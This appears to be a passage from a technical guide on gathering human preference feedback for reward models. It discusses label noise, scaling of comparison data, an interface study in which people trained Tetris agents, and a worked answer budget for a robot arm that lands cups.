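To measure information content, they converted each reply into a vector, a list of numbers representing its meaning. They calculated the cosine similarity of the two vectors in each pair of replies, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. They called a pair "high information" if the similarity was below 0.8, and compared these pairs with an equal number of random ones. Choosing dissimilar replies often helped the smallest model but made little difference to the larger ones. Dissimilarity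 is a weak measure of informativeness because it doesn't depend on what the learner has already learned.

Wu's experiments show that accuracy alone can make noisy data look harmless. Reversing 10% of the labels lowered a reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. But reversing between 16% and 33% of them, depending on the model, halved the average gap it predicted between the better and worse replies. Wu then had the reward models choose the best of up to 64 replies. The more labels were reversed in training, the less their choices improved on random selection, as judged by a model trained on the original labels. With 50% reversed, there was no improvement, although the reward model's own scores kept rising.

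The most direct recent evidence on quantity comes from Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias's *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (2026). They trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and used each to choose among up to 8,192 chatbot replies. A much larger reward model supplied the comparisons and also scored the chosen replies. The best achievable improvement grew in line with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

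That growth is very slow. On the fitted curve, half of the improvement between 600 and 300,000 comparisons comes by about 10,000, and the other half takes another 290,000.

The researchers then repeated the experiment with errors in 33.6% of the 300,000 labels. The same pattern held, though the fit was slightly looser. This supports collecting more comparisons, since they still helped despite random errors. But the simulated errors were mild because they followed the Bradley-Terry model. They fell mostly on near-ties, and every pair was still at least as likely to get the right label as the wrong one. When Wu instead reversed every label on the closest 30% of pairs, the reward model lost nearly all of its useful signal.

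Aouad and colleagues also excluded duplicate pairs, and their labels came from the same model that judged the results. More data therefore couldn't lead the learner towards a different goal, as it can when people misread a question. Their results support collecting more answers when the questions are varied and the errors are random. However, Shen and colleagues found that a large dataset can still produce worse results than a small one that suits the task better. Neither study tested whether more data can make up for mistakes that people share.

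### Encouraging people to give more feedback

*Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward* (Li, Whiteson and colleagues, 2015) tested what happens when an interface encourages people to give more feedback. In the experiment, 51 people trained agents to play Tetris using TAMER, a method that learns from praise and criticism. They could train their agents as often as they liked for a week. One group saw a graph of the agent's uncertainty, another saw a graph of its scores, and a third saw neither.

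| What people saw | People | Amount of feedback | Lines the final agent cleared per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| No graph | 16 | 1 (baseline) | 927 |
| The agent's uncertainty | 19 | 3.9 times the baseline | 645 |
| The agent's performance | 16 | 1.7 times the baseline | 1,242 |

Both graphs clearly increased the amount of feedback. Trainers who saw the uncertainty graph gave the most, but their agents performed worst on average, while agents whose trainers saw the performance graph did best. These differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24 and p = 0.27 against the group with no graph). The experiment is good evidence that more feedback doesn't necessarily produce a better agent, but weak evidence that an uncertainty graph does harm or that a performance graph helps.

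The researchers suspected that people were trying to lower the uncertainty bars instead of improving the agent's play. The bars were based on how close the current situation was to ones that had already received feedback, so any feedback, right or wrong, would lower them. To test this, the researchers took the feedback from people who had seen no graph and added random praise or criticism to 25% of the moves those people hadn't rated. Agents trained on this altered feedback performed about as well as agents trained by people who had seen the uncertainty bars. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because people could have had other reasons for their feedback.

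Paying people per answer or showing them a running count would be risky for the cup project. It would be safer to show them how the arm's landings have changed and let them skip pairs they have no opinion about.

### A worked budget

Suppose five people will give 140 answers each, 700 in all, and a force sensor supplies the right answers for the reference pairs. This is a reasonable starting plan:

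| Use | Answers | Reason for the share | Sign that it should change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New queries, one answer each | 405 (58%) | New pairs usually teach the learner more than extra votes on old ones | Reduce it if new answers stop improving predictions on the reference pairs |
| Extra raters: two more people on each of 60 pairs | 120 (17%) | Corrects likely mistakes and measures agreement | Reduce it if the extra answers nearly always match the first |
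| Reference pairs: 20 per person | 100 (14%) | Measures accuracy and reveals shared bias | Increase it if errors seem to lean one way or the arm's behaviour changes |
| Repeats: 15 per person | 75 (11%) | Shows whether each person's answers are stable | Reduce it once people prove steady; increase it if answers start to change |

Most of the new queries should be those with the highest information gain. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) found that a method based on information gain got more from each human answer when the budget was tight. About 40 of the new queries should be random, so that the designer can still measure quality on typical pairs.

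Of the 60 pairs that go to extra raters, 20 should come from those random queries to give a fair estimate of agreement. The other 40 should be the pairs whose answers the reward model fits worst. Some of these answers will be mistakes, and others will be correct ones that the model hasn't learned from yet, so the designer shouldn't simply delete them.

The designer can avoid collecting some of these answers by stopping early. *Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget* (2024) describes a rule for collecting answers about an item until confidence in its label passes a threshold, up to a maximum number of answers. If people are right 80% of the time and the threshold is 90%, two matching answers are enough, since they give 94% confidence. If the first two disagree, the designer asks a third person about the item.

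Each of the five people should judge a different set of 20 reference pairs, for 100 pairs in total. The gentle landing should be the slower one in half of the pairs and the quicker one in the other half. With 50 answers of each kind, the group's results would usually reveal a strong shared preference for slowness. Twenty answers per person are also enough to identify someone who has the buttons reversed.

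These checks use 295 of the 700 answers in the budget, or 42%. Ignoring anything the learner gains from the checks themselves, the 405 new answers would each have to be worth 1.73 times as much to make up for the loss. If the checks lead to changes that cut errors from 30% to 20%, the 405 are worth about 910 answers at the old error rate, which is more than the full 700. If errors fall only from 10% to 8%, the 405 are worth about 450, and the learner would have gained more from using the whole budget for new queries. The designer can't know which case applies without checking, so it makes sense to do about half of the reference pairs and repeats in the first 150 answers and then revise the plan.

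A larger project can use a much smaller share of its answers for checks. With 7,000 answers from the same five people, it could double every check to watch for drift and still have more than 90% of the answers left for new queries. A project should also expect to discard some answers. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* removed 151 of 972 judgments because of incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or other unusual behaviour. At that rate, a project would need to collect about 830 answers to keep 700.

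If people are right less than half the time on some kind of landing, the designer should stop collecting answers about it until they have changed the camera angle or the question. If people are accurate but the reward model has stopped improving, the next clips should show new situations, such as full cups or a higher table. If every reward that still fits the answers would lead the arm to land the cup in the same way, the project can stop collecting feedback, even if some money is left.
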